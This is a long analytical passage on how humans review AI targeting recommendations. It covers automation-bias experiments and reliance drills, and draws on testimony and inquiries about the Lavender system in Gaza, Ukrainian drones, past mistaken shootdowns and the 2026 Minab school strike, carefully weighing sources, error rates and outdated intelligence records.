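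**The tool's own accuracy.** Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a detector's errors when it becomes more accurate. If an upgrade halved the town's wrong nominations from 495 to about 248, but reviewers caught only 60% of them instead of 80%, about 99 would go forward, the same number as before.

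**Expertise.** *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies reporting automation bias often used paid online participants with no stake in the task. When specialists did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The cadets' results fit this pattern. Training can also help in the short term. The intelligence analysts got better at spotting AI-generated images after a brief course that used many visual examples, but the researchers did not test whether the improvement lasted.

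Participants in the drone and aircraft studies gave their own answer before they received advice. A reviewer who uses a platform like Maven usually sees the tool's box and label first. None of the studies compared the two orders, so their results may not apply to a reviewer who never forms an independent opinion.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers clearly improved their accuracy when the model was right, but produced no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making users think for a set period before they receive advice, and cite a meal-planning experiment in which such interventions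 reduced overtrust. Whether this would work in targeting is an open question.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US cadets who worked with a robot or human assistant for three months, then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After the assistant's advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their judgement, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The task was a moral dilemma, not image classification, but the result suggests that a second reviewer should decide before learning the first reviewer's conclusion as well as the machine's.

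**Displayed confidence.** The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. In the full nine-country sample, the same description raised switching after AI advice by less than 2 percentage points. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in general, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A tool with a badly calibrated confidence score could also sway reviewers without helping them judge whether its output is right, although these studies did not test numerical scores such as 0.83.

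Reviewers cannot easily use intuition to make up for a poor score. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched the start of simulated spacecraft landings and predicted whether each landing would succeed. They were right 68% of the time when a human was flying and 58% when an AI was, and they did not notice the difference.

None of these experiments gave some reviewers evidence the tool had not used and withheld it from others, so the size of its effect is unknown. But without such evidence, no reviewer could catch an error like the earlier one about the bus depot.

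### From test participants to targeting teams

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were suitable participants because there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. The later West Point result weakens that argument, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Error rates from students or online volunteers should therefore not be applied directly to a targeting team.

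The cadets' rates also should not be assumed to apply to reviewers in real operations. The cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus, with no fatigue, no danger and no superior waiting for an answer. They also received wrong advice about half the time, and reviewers may behave differently with another mix of right and wrong nominations.

A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes an experiment in which some flight crews received automated cues that were sometimes wrong. These crews made the errors the wrong cues prompted more often than crews using paper checklists did, and they talked less before deciding. If the same happens in a targeting cell, adding people may not add many independent checks.

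The pressure to produce targets is also hard to simulate. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior US military official said that demand for new targets grows after the first two weeks of a conflict, as forces work through their prepared lists. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgement.

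An operator can test its own reviewers instead of relying on laboratory figures. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately inserting errors into an AI system's output and recording whether users report them. In its hypothetical military example, staff can find the errors by comparing the AI's conclusions with other available data.

If a team catches all of 14 independent planted errors, the operator can say with 95% confidence that its catch rate for errors of that kind is above 80%. If it catches 40 of 50, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 89%. The drill should match a normal shift in pace and share of wrong nominations, and its planted errors should include outdated records as well as misread images. It should also include nominations that the organisers have confirmed are correct, to measure how many the team rejects by mistake.

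## Operators' accounts from Gaza and Ukraine

Experiments and drills measure how reviewers perform on designed tasks. Outsiders usually learn what reviewers do in a war only when some reviewers talk to journalists. These reviewers can describe shortcuts, pressure from superiors and sudden rule changes that no test designer thought of. But they speak from memory, readers can seldom see the records, and those who agree to talk are not a random sample of reviewers.

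### Lavender, according to six officers

The best-known testimony concerns Lavender, a program that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, quotes six Israeli intelligence officers who used AI to find targets during the war. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the list of potential targets peaked at 37,000 people.

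Lavender worked mainly from patterns in surveillance data, not from images. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everybody else. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a similar machine in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

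Lavender's error rate therefore doesn't show how often a detector mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The officers' accounts are still relevant to perception tools because the later steps are the same. Both kinds of system score candidates from a mostly civilian population and nominate those that pass a threshold, and a reviewer with little time then checks the nominations.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender, or a tool with the same underlying technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Developers using this method have a list of confirmed militants and a much larger group of people whose status they don't know. When the tool marks someone from the larger group, the training data cannot show whether that person is a militant. Developers can measure the errors only by investigating a sample of the marked people by other means.

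### The check behind the 90% figure

According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

Because the staff sampled people who had been marked, the other 10% is a false discovery rate, the share of marked people who were marked wrongly. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 14%. Among 37,000 marked people, about 2,600 to 5,100 would be wrongly marked.

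Ten per cent would be a very good result in such a population. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 wrong marks would mean a false alarm rate of about 0.16%, roughly one-thirtieth of the hypothetical town tool's 5%. The rate is this low partly because women and children are easy to exclude. If all 3,700 were among, say, 500,000 civilian men, the rate for those men would be about 0.7%.

The check may also have been too lenient. Staff who consulted the same phone records as Lavender would have confirmed many of its mistakes, like the reviewers who relied on the bus depot's old register. It is also unclear what counted as a mistake. Abraham writes in one place that the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the wrongly marked 10% did not belong to its military wing. A civil defence worker employed by the Hamas government might count as correctly marked by the first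 standard but not by the second.

The developers may have built the same confusion into the tool. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A tool trained on such examples will flag people like them.

### A threshold that moved

B. told Abraham that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. At times the army also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the machine then began to mark police officers and civil defence staff.

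A sample taken at one threshold cannot establish the error rate at a lower one. Suppose a system marked 20,000 people at the original threshold, 10% of them wrongly, and the army then lowered the threshold, which added 17,000 more people, 30% of them wrongly marked. The error rate for the whole list would rise to about 19%. But if the army had already attacked everyone it could find above the old threshold, all the new targets would come from the added group, and 30% of them would be wrongly marked.

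In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German outlet netzpolitik.org, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) say the military adjusted the threshold to the aircraft and ammunition it had available. That would be hard to defend under the cost rule described earlier. Spare aircraft can justify attacking targets that already qualified but had to wait. They do not make it less serious to kill a civilian or more serious to leave a militant alone, so they do not justify lowering the confidence required for a person to qualify as a target.

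David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions about Israel's use of AI, since outsiders had no access to the system. He added that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. The officers' account fits that description fairly well, since a tool that marks more civilians after someone lowers its threshold is working as designed.

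### Twenty seconds

The sources said that the only identity check before an attack on a suspected junior militant was to make sure that the person was male. The army assumed that a woman marked as a target had probably been marked by mistake, because the military wings had no female members. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human".

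Listening for a male voice could expose an error only when the person wrongly marked was female, such as a militant's wife who now had his phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would miss these. If 20 of every 100 wrongly marked people were women, it would remove those 20 and pass the 80 men.

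Other parts of the process could also introduce errors. A separate program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person's phone appeared to have entered the family home. Abraham reports that the person was sometimes not there when the bomb fell. Such location errors would not have shown up in the sample of several hundred people, even if every rating in it was correct.

Some of the six sources defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that nobody in a war has time to investigate every junior militant, so the army has to accept a margin of error. Because these sources defended the practice, they are less likely to have invented it to embarrass the army.

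### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, denying that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. In a longer explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must independently examine every proposed target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It adds that a person's presence in the database cannot be the only reason to treat them as a target.

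Much of what the IDF says about its procedures could be true even if the six officers are right about what they did. An analyst who is required to examine each name may still have only 20 seconds for each one.

The two sides contradict each other more directly on prediction. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Abraham quotes the same officer saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The officer also emphasised that people take the final decisions. He spoke months before the war, when he had no reason to make the system look bad. His presentation is consistent with the denial only if he was describing a different tool or the IDF had stopped using it. There is therefore good support for the claim that Israeli intelligence built a tool with scores and a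 threshold. The 10% error rate and the 20-second check depend on the accounts of anonymous officers.

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch also found data that the military had apparently published by accident in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures that matched a census about ten years old. An estimate of civilians near a target could be badly wrong if it used such figures after most of a district had fled or other families had moved in. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm what the data was for, or document when or where the military used any of the four digital tools the organisation examined.

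The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. These claims are also hard to check, because an outsider would need error counts from before and after the tools were introduced.

The number of staff would also be useful evidence. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, it would take 100 analysts 37 days, working ten hours a day. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, argues that the number of targets struck makes it less likely that people thoroughly analysed each one. It also says that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

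### The witnesses in *NAZA*

In September 2026 Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli witnesses. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports that one witness said Lavender had a 15% margin of error and had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members.

This does not necessarily contradict the earlier figures of 10% and 37,000, since a person can have several phones and the two witnesses may have had different months or thresholds in mind. It also confirms them only weakly, because Abraham was involved in both investigations. Woodcock and Rehak repeat the 10%, but they relied particularly on Abraham's reporting, so they do not provide a third measurement.

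The Times of Israel also criticises the film for giving no date, place or second source for a strike that reportedly killed an elderly woman and her family because of Lavender's analysis. The newspaper found that some subtitles were more definite than the spoken Hebrew. One subtitle changed a remark that a man and his family were in a house into a statement that they would die.

The filmmakers reply that they checked the testimony. Abraham said they had used more than 100 confidential sources over three years, with several for every key claim, according to UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel*. The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026) describes a television interview in which the Israeli journalist Raviv Drucker said that he himself had several times been unable to verify soldiers'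 testimony or had found it inaccurate. Abraham replied that editors at the Guardian had access to the film's raw material.

The witnesses have good reason to stay anonymous. Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* (2026) reports that the culture minister accused the directors of treason and the army's chief of staff promised to examine legal action against those involved in the film. But without names or roles, viewers cannot tell whether a witness saw a decision or heard about it later.

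In a related objection, quoted in Fabian's *'Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous'*, the IDF says that the witnesses mostly describe early intelligence work and not the planning and approval of strikes. The Guardian answered that they included people involved in final authorisation, as The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, which is hostile to the film, acknowledges. The Chronicle reasonably asks whether those people made the claims about final decisions.

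An intelligence officer is a good witness to how long he spent on a name and whether his superiors lowered the threshold, but he may know much less about what happened afterwards. The disputed limits on civilian deaths are an example. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. According to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026), the IDF puts such thresholds much lower and says they determined when a strike needed approval from a more senior commander, who could refuse it. A junior officer could remember a number correctly but misunderstand its purpose. However, one of Abraham's sources said specifically that no special permission was necessary.

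A lawyer or commander who later reviews a strike for approval would also need information about the target's identity to correct Lavender's mistakes. If they consider only how many bystanders may die, they will not discover that the intended target is the wrong man.

### Ukrainian limits on automatic targeting

The Ukrainian testimony is much thinner, but it comes from a named source, Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, a company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. He told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in "massive offensive operations", where forces are in the open, but said a human operator always commands the strike to keep civilians from being hit.

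Matviyuk has an interest in presenting his company as responsible, but he also has an interest in selling drones, which makes his admission about missed targets more believable. He does not oppose autonomy in principle, and said his company wants to reduce the human part of the drone operator's job.

"Less than half" appears to be a detection rate. He doesn't give the number of trials or the false alarm rate. "Capture" could mean that the software notices a vehicle or that it locks on to one a person has already chosen. If it means noticing, camouflage also affects civilians, because a larger share of the software's nominations would be wrong. In the town, halving the hypothetical tool's detection rate to 45% would raise that share from 85% to about 92%.

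His preference for massed forces resembles the US planners' argument about ships at sea. If nearly every vehicle in view is military, few nominations can be wrong. That advantage would disappear if an attacking column entered a village and the drone began scanning parked cars.

Military Times reports that every other Ukrainian drone company it spoke to also leaves the final decision to a human. It does not say how many it spoke to, and companies with a different practice may have been less willing to talk. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, along with Russia's Zala Lancet, among autonomous weapons that use AI in critical functions. Both sides therefore have this capability, although crews may still choose to command each attack themselves. Matviyuk's "always" is best read as describing his own company's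 practice.

Jamming makes the practice harder to follow. The Ukrainian "last mile" module described earlier steers a drone to its target after the link to the pilot has failed. If the pilot chose the target beforehand, a human commanded the strike, but nobody can call it off. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target and flies at 25 metres a second takes another 20 seconds to arrive. In that time a person can walk about 28 metres, enough to leave a house and reach the vehicle under attack. The tracker could also switch to a similar vehicle nearby. A drone that searches for a new target after losing its link is even more dangerous, because no person has looked at what it attacks.

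### Different choices about the same risks

The accounts from Gaza and Ukraine describe very different tools, but in both places people had to decide how much to rely on software that made mistakes.

| Choice | Lavender, as the six officers described it | Aero Center's drones, as Matviyuk described them |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Lower when targets ran short | Not described |
| Setting | Almost the whole population, with attacks on family homes | Automatic targeting suits massed forces in the open |
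| Human role | A brief check that a junior suspect is male | An operator commands every strike |

The IDF would dispute everything in the Lavender column. If the officers are right, the army accepted weaker evidence when it ran short of targets. Matviyuk limited what the software could do without a person because detection was poor.

The Ukrainian choice may also have been easier. A pilot already watching one drone's video can decide on the strike with little extra work, while a list of 37,000 names would take thousands of hours to research. The pilot can also see the object under attack, whereas Lavender's reviewer reportedly listened for a male voice. But neither source gives the share of mistakes that the human caught, and a pilot with a blurred picture and a few seconds to decide may also miss a civilian.

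### The missing denominators

If B. is telling the truth, at least one Israeli officer approved targets after 20 seconds, but his testimony cannot show whether this was normal in other units or how long it continued. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* builds a legal analysis around the Lavender story but, for this reason, treats the story only as an illustration and calls its factual basis debated.

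Woodcock and Rehak cite a figure from the arms company Elbit Systems of 850,000 targets detected in Gaza and Lebanon by the end of 2025, and suggest that the IDF had targeted half of Gaza's population and infrastructure or more. The figure can seem more precise than it is, because a count of detections can include the same lorry many times. It also does not show how many detections led to an attack.

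To calculate how often Lavender's errors led to attacks on civilians, an investigator would need to know how many marked people the army attacked, how many names reviewers rejected, and how many of the people attacked were not militants. Calculating its detection rate would also require the number of militants it missed. For the Ukrainian drones, the missing figures include how often civilians were nearby, how often the pilot cancelled a strike, and how many attacks continued after the link failed.

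Armed forces could collect much of this themselves by recording the threshold in force each day, the time spent on each name and what they learn after an attack. RUSI repeats a claim from Abraham's article that the IDF stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants. Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* reports the IDF's reply that it does assess its strikes and that this has led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Counting the misidentified people in those reviews would still not give an error rate for all strikes, because the IDF probably reviewed incidents that had already raised concern. To estimate that rate, it would have to investigate a random sample of all its strikes.

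## Inquiries into mistaken attacks

An official inquiry can get evidence that journalists rarely see, such as radar recordings, database entries and interviews with everyone who handled a target, so it can often find the step where a mistake began. Two older inquiries into computer-assisted identification without machine learning traced similar mistakes to very different steps.

### Iran Air 655

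On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the crew had misread data from the ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew concluded that the plane was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, although it was actually flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

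The mistaken version also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with the first statement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said that the plane was between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and diving, at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at 400 to 475 miles an hour, inside the corridor.

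The crew had very little time. The airliner was nine miles away when the missiles destroyed it, a little over a minute's flight at its real speed. Fogarty wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted Lieutenant Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain.

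Time reported in 1988 that Navy leaders had feared Aegis would be blamed, but the blame fell on its operators instead. Design is also partly at fault when a frightened person can easily misread a correct number. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices that display critical information on approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators. Neither measure limited where a crew could use the system, for example near a civilian air route. Nobody was disciplined, and the memorandum approving Fogarty (1988), *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, called for an administrative censure to be withdrawn.

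### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, ZG710, as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew of two. The Patriot system had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the radar display showed the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards the battery's operators. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. When they got no reply, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

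The display correctly showed the computer's classification, and the crew read it correctly. The British board of inquiry therefore looked at how the designers and commanders had set up the system. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the failure of the Tornado's IFF, the wide classification criteria in the Patriot's software, and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft. The software's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

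Wide criteria do little harm where almost everything in the air is a missile, but near a friendly airbase they can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5,000 allied flights pass a battery, 1% have a broken transponder, and a tenth of those descend on a path that fits the criteria. Five friendly aircraft then look like missiles and fail to reply. If the enemy fires two missiles, five of the seven alarms are false, and if it fires none, all five are false.

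A pilot may not know that the transponder has failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF seemed to its crew to be working normally, although the board suspected a power failure. The battery also had few other ways to discover its mistake. According to FlightGlobal, vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, so it was operating in autonomous mode, and its operators were newly trained. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was cut off from other units, not that it fired without a person. An operator could limit the system's use by forbidding a battery to fire on this classification near friendly air routes unless it has a working link to other units.

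A Patriot also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) notes.

The Navy found a related problem after the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US jets and shot one down in December 2024. A data link had failed for about three hours that evening, and the ship's system listed the two aircraft as "unknown" instead of "friendly". According to Air Force Times (2025), investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" among the crew that the link and the IFF system were working properly.

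### The evidence about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and its grounds. The fullest account so far is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg of a "cascade of preventable failures".

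Sources differ on the death toll. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, but in September it reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Iranian Red Crescent put the toll at 175, which Reuters had not independently confirmed when it published *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

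The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike is still not public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command. The investigators submitted their report in April, according to an earlier Bloomberg story, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In October, sources said that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that the House and Senate were both considering clauses in the annual defence bill to force its release. On 26 November, after the midterms, O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon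 had yet to release the findings.

A separate intelligence review had also stalled by July. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarises a CNN report, describes three phases of damage assessment. The first two took less than a week and confirmed that US forces had hit the school. The third, which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally carries out, would examine why US forces hit it, but the Pentagon had not authorised it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which covers the same CNN report, describes the review as delayed, so it may still take place.

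What the public knows about the causes therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials. Satellite images independently confirm what the site looked like, but outsiders cannot check what the officials say about databases, warnings and decisions.

### From naval base to school

The school was once part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The table combines dates from the two Bloomberg stories and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

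| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the building and the base in one compound | Guard facility |
| By 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance | Guard facility |
| By 2017 | Dividing walls and entrances apparently complete | Guard facility |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Guard facility |
| 2019 | Operating as a school | An analyst notes changes in a separate system, but the main label stays the same |
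| 2019 to 2026 | Operating as a school | Several more reviews leave the label unchanged |

This was an outdated-record error. The label was probably right when somebody first entered it. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Centcom officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The missiles appear to have gone where Centcom sent them, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped.

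Old images explain only part of the failure. Targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report that appears in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Images of that age would date from early 2019, when the walls were already up, and commercial images from 2018 show the painted walls and the football pitch. Either the officials' images were older or less clear than the report suggests, or they contained signs of a school that nobody recognised.

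There was evidence beyond the satellite images. Reuters found that the school had a website and years of other online activity, including photographs of its pupils. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families. An analyst could have checked who used the building by searching for its name online, without a better sensor or detector.

### Databases that did not share corrections

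The analyst who noticed changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the database the US uses to develop its targets. The New York Times reported that the analyst also told one other person. Neither step changed the label, and the information never reached commanders.

That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. The Government Accountability Office wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Both systems are in use, but MIDB is still the authoritative source under a targeting document that the Pentagon revised in April 2026.

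According to the Los Angeles Times story, MIDB serves as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. A single wrong entry could therefore make a school a possible target and also keep it off the no-strike list, and comparing the two lists would reveal no conflict. An independent check would need a list of protected sites from another source, such as education records or commercial maps.

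People inside the intelligence services knew of the problem long before Minab. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the services began to update several thousand targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Because updates can take this long, an operator cannot leave them until the last few days before an attack.

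### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but Maven Smart System reduced much of that work to several minutes. The school was in Maven under its old label and became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

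Straight Arrow News summarises a CNN report from July in which three sources said that the Pentagon's systems marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. According to the report, senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

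By contrast, the Bloomberg investigation, as summarised by The New Indian Express, suggests that confidence in the building's military classification stayed high through every stage of review. Both accounts could be true. A warning about a record's age does not show that the building is now a school, and busy staff may have seen it as paperwork. Later reviewers may also never have seen the warning. Preventing a repeat would require a firm rule if staff ignored the warning, or better software if they never received it.

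US planners moved quickly because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a reason to strike important targets early, but a weak reason to include a fixed building with an outdated record. Under the earlier cost rule, the loss from leaving it out would be the delay until somebody obtained a current image. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished such pre-planned targets from those that forces find during combat. She told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing", especially when a country launches an operation by choice.

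Several people handled the target. US doctrine traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. These stages seem to have added few independent checks, because a lawyer and a commander who both read "Guard facility" are relying on whoever entered those words. The reviewers who confirmed the hypothetical bus depot from its old register had the same problem.

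US doctrine also offers an optional process called target vetting, in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this process for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether the command used the optional process.

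### The missing civilian-protection review

After a US drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. They mapped where civilians lived and worked, assessed who might be present and suggested strikes with less risk. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration dissolved the programme months before the Iran war. Its staff fell from about 200 to fewer than 20. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts.

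No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. Officials told Bloomberg that the review was missed because of the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the group in planning. Given that decision, restoring the posts alone would not have led to the group's involvement.

Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. For this strike, however, Bloomberg writes that it is unclear whether the checks would have led anyone to question the site. A reviewer who used only MIDB might also have approved it. But a reviewer mapping the civilian surroundings would at least have been looking for schools, while a targeting analyst mainly looks for military objects.

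Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that service members now use Maven and another AI tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment. If Maven draws on the same record to identify a target and to assess its surroundings, the assessment cannot correct a mistaken identification.

### The dispute over AI's part

The school's military label dated from when the site was a base, and people failed to change it. No published account establishes that image-recognition software labelled the school military. Even a carefully measured false alarm rate for a detector would therefore not have predicted this error.

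In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published on the news site Semafor in March, Albergotti (2026) argued that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Former military officials and people who knew aspects of the bombing campaign told him that the US mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while a fixed compound like the one in Minab would probably have been on a list that the military had compiled over decades.

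Six months later, officials from the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the data the system uses or for spotting faults in that data. It also said no evidence pointed to an error by its software.

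These accounts are largely compatible. Some people may have failed to correct the label, and others may then have trusted the software to detect the error. Palantir can be right about its contract even if users believed something else about the product. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often make assumptions that differ from the contract. Like the Gettysburg's crew, the Centcom staff seem to have relied on a safeguard that did not exist.

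The two reports conflict over how much AI mattered. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know what the inquiry found, because several had taken part in it. Albergotti's sources largely described how US targeting normally works, and he uses phrases such as "would have been" when describing this case. His conclusion that people made the original error is well supported, but the software may still have affected what happened next.

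Maven's influence on the choice of target is harder to assess. The New Indian Express cites a Washington Post report that the US was using the system to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude model, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. None of these reports shows which component, if any, moved the school up the list. If software did, it raised the priority of a target that was already listed by mistake.

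Albergotti also writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than human analysts. The likelihood depends heavily on the tool and its inputs. In the Vals AI experiment, one current model marked the same school as a military target in 69% of standard trials, although the images showed the dividing wall. A program that compared images from 2013 and 2018 would have had an easier task, because it would only have needed to report a change.

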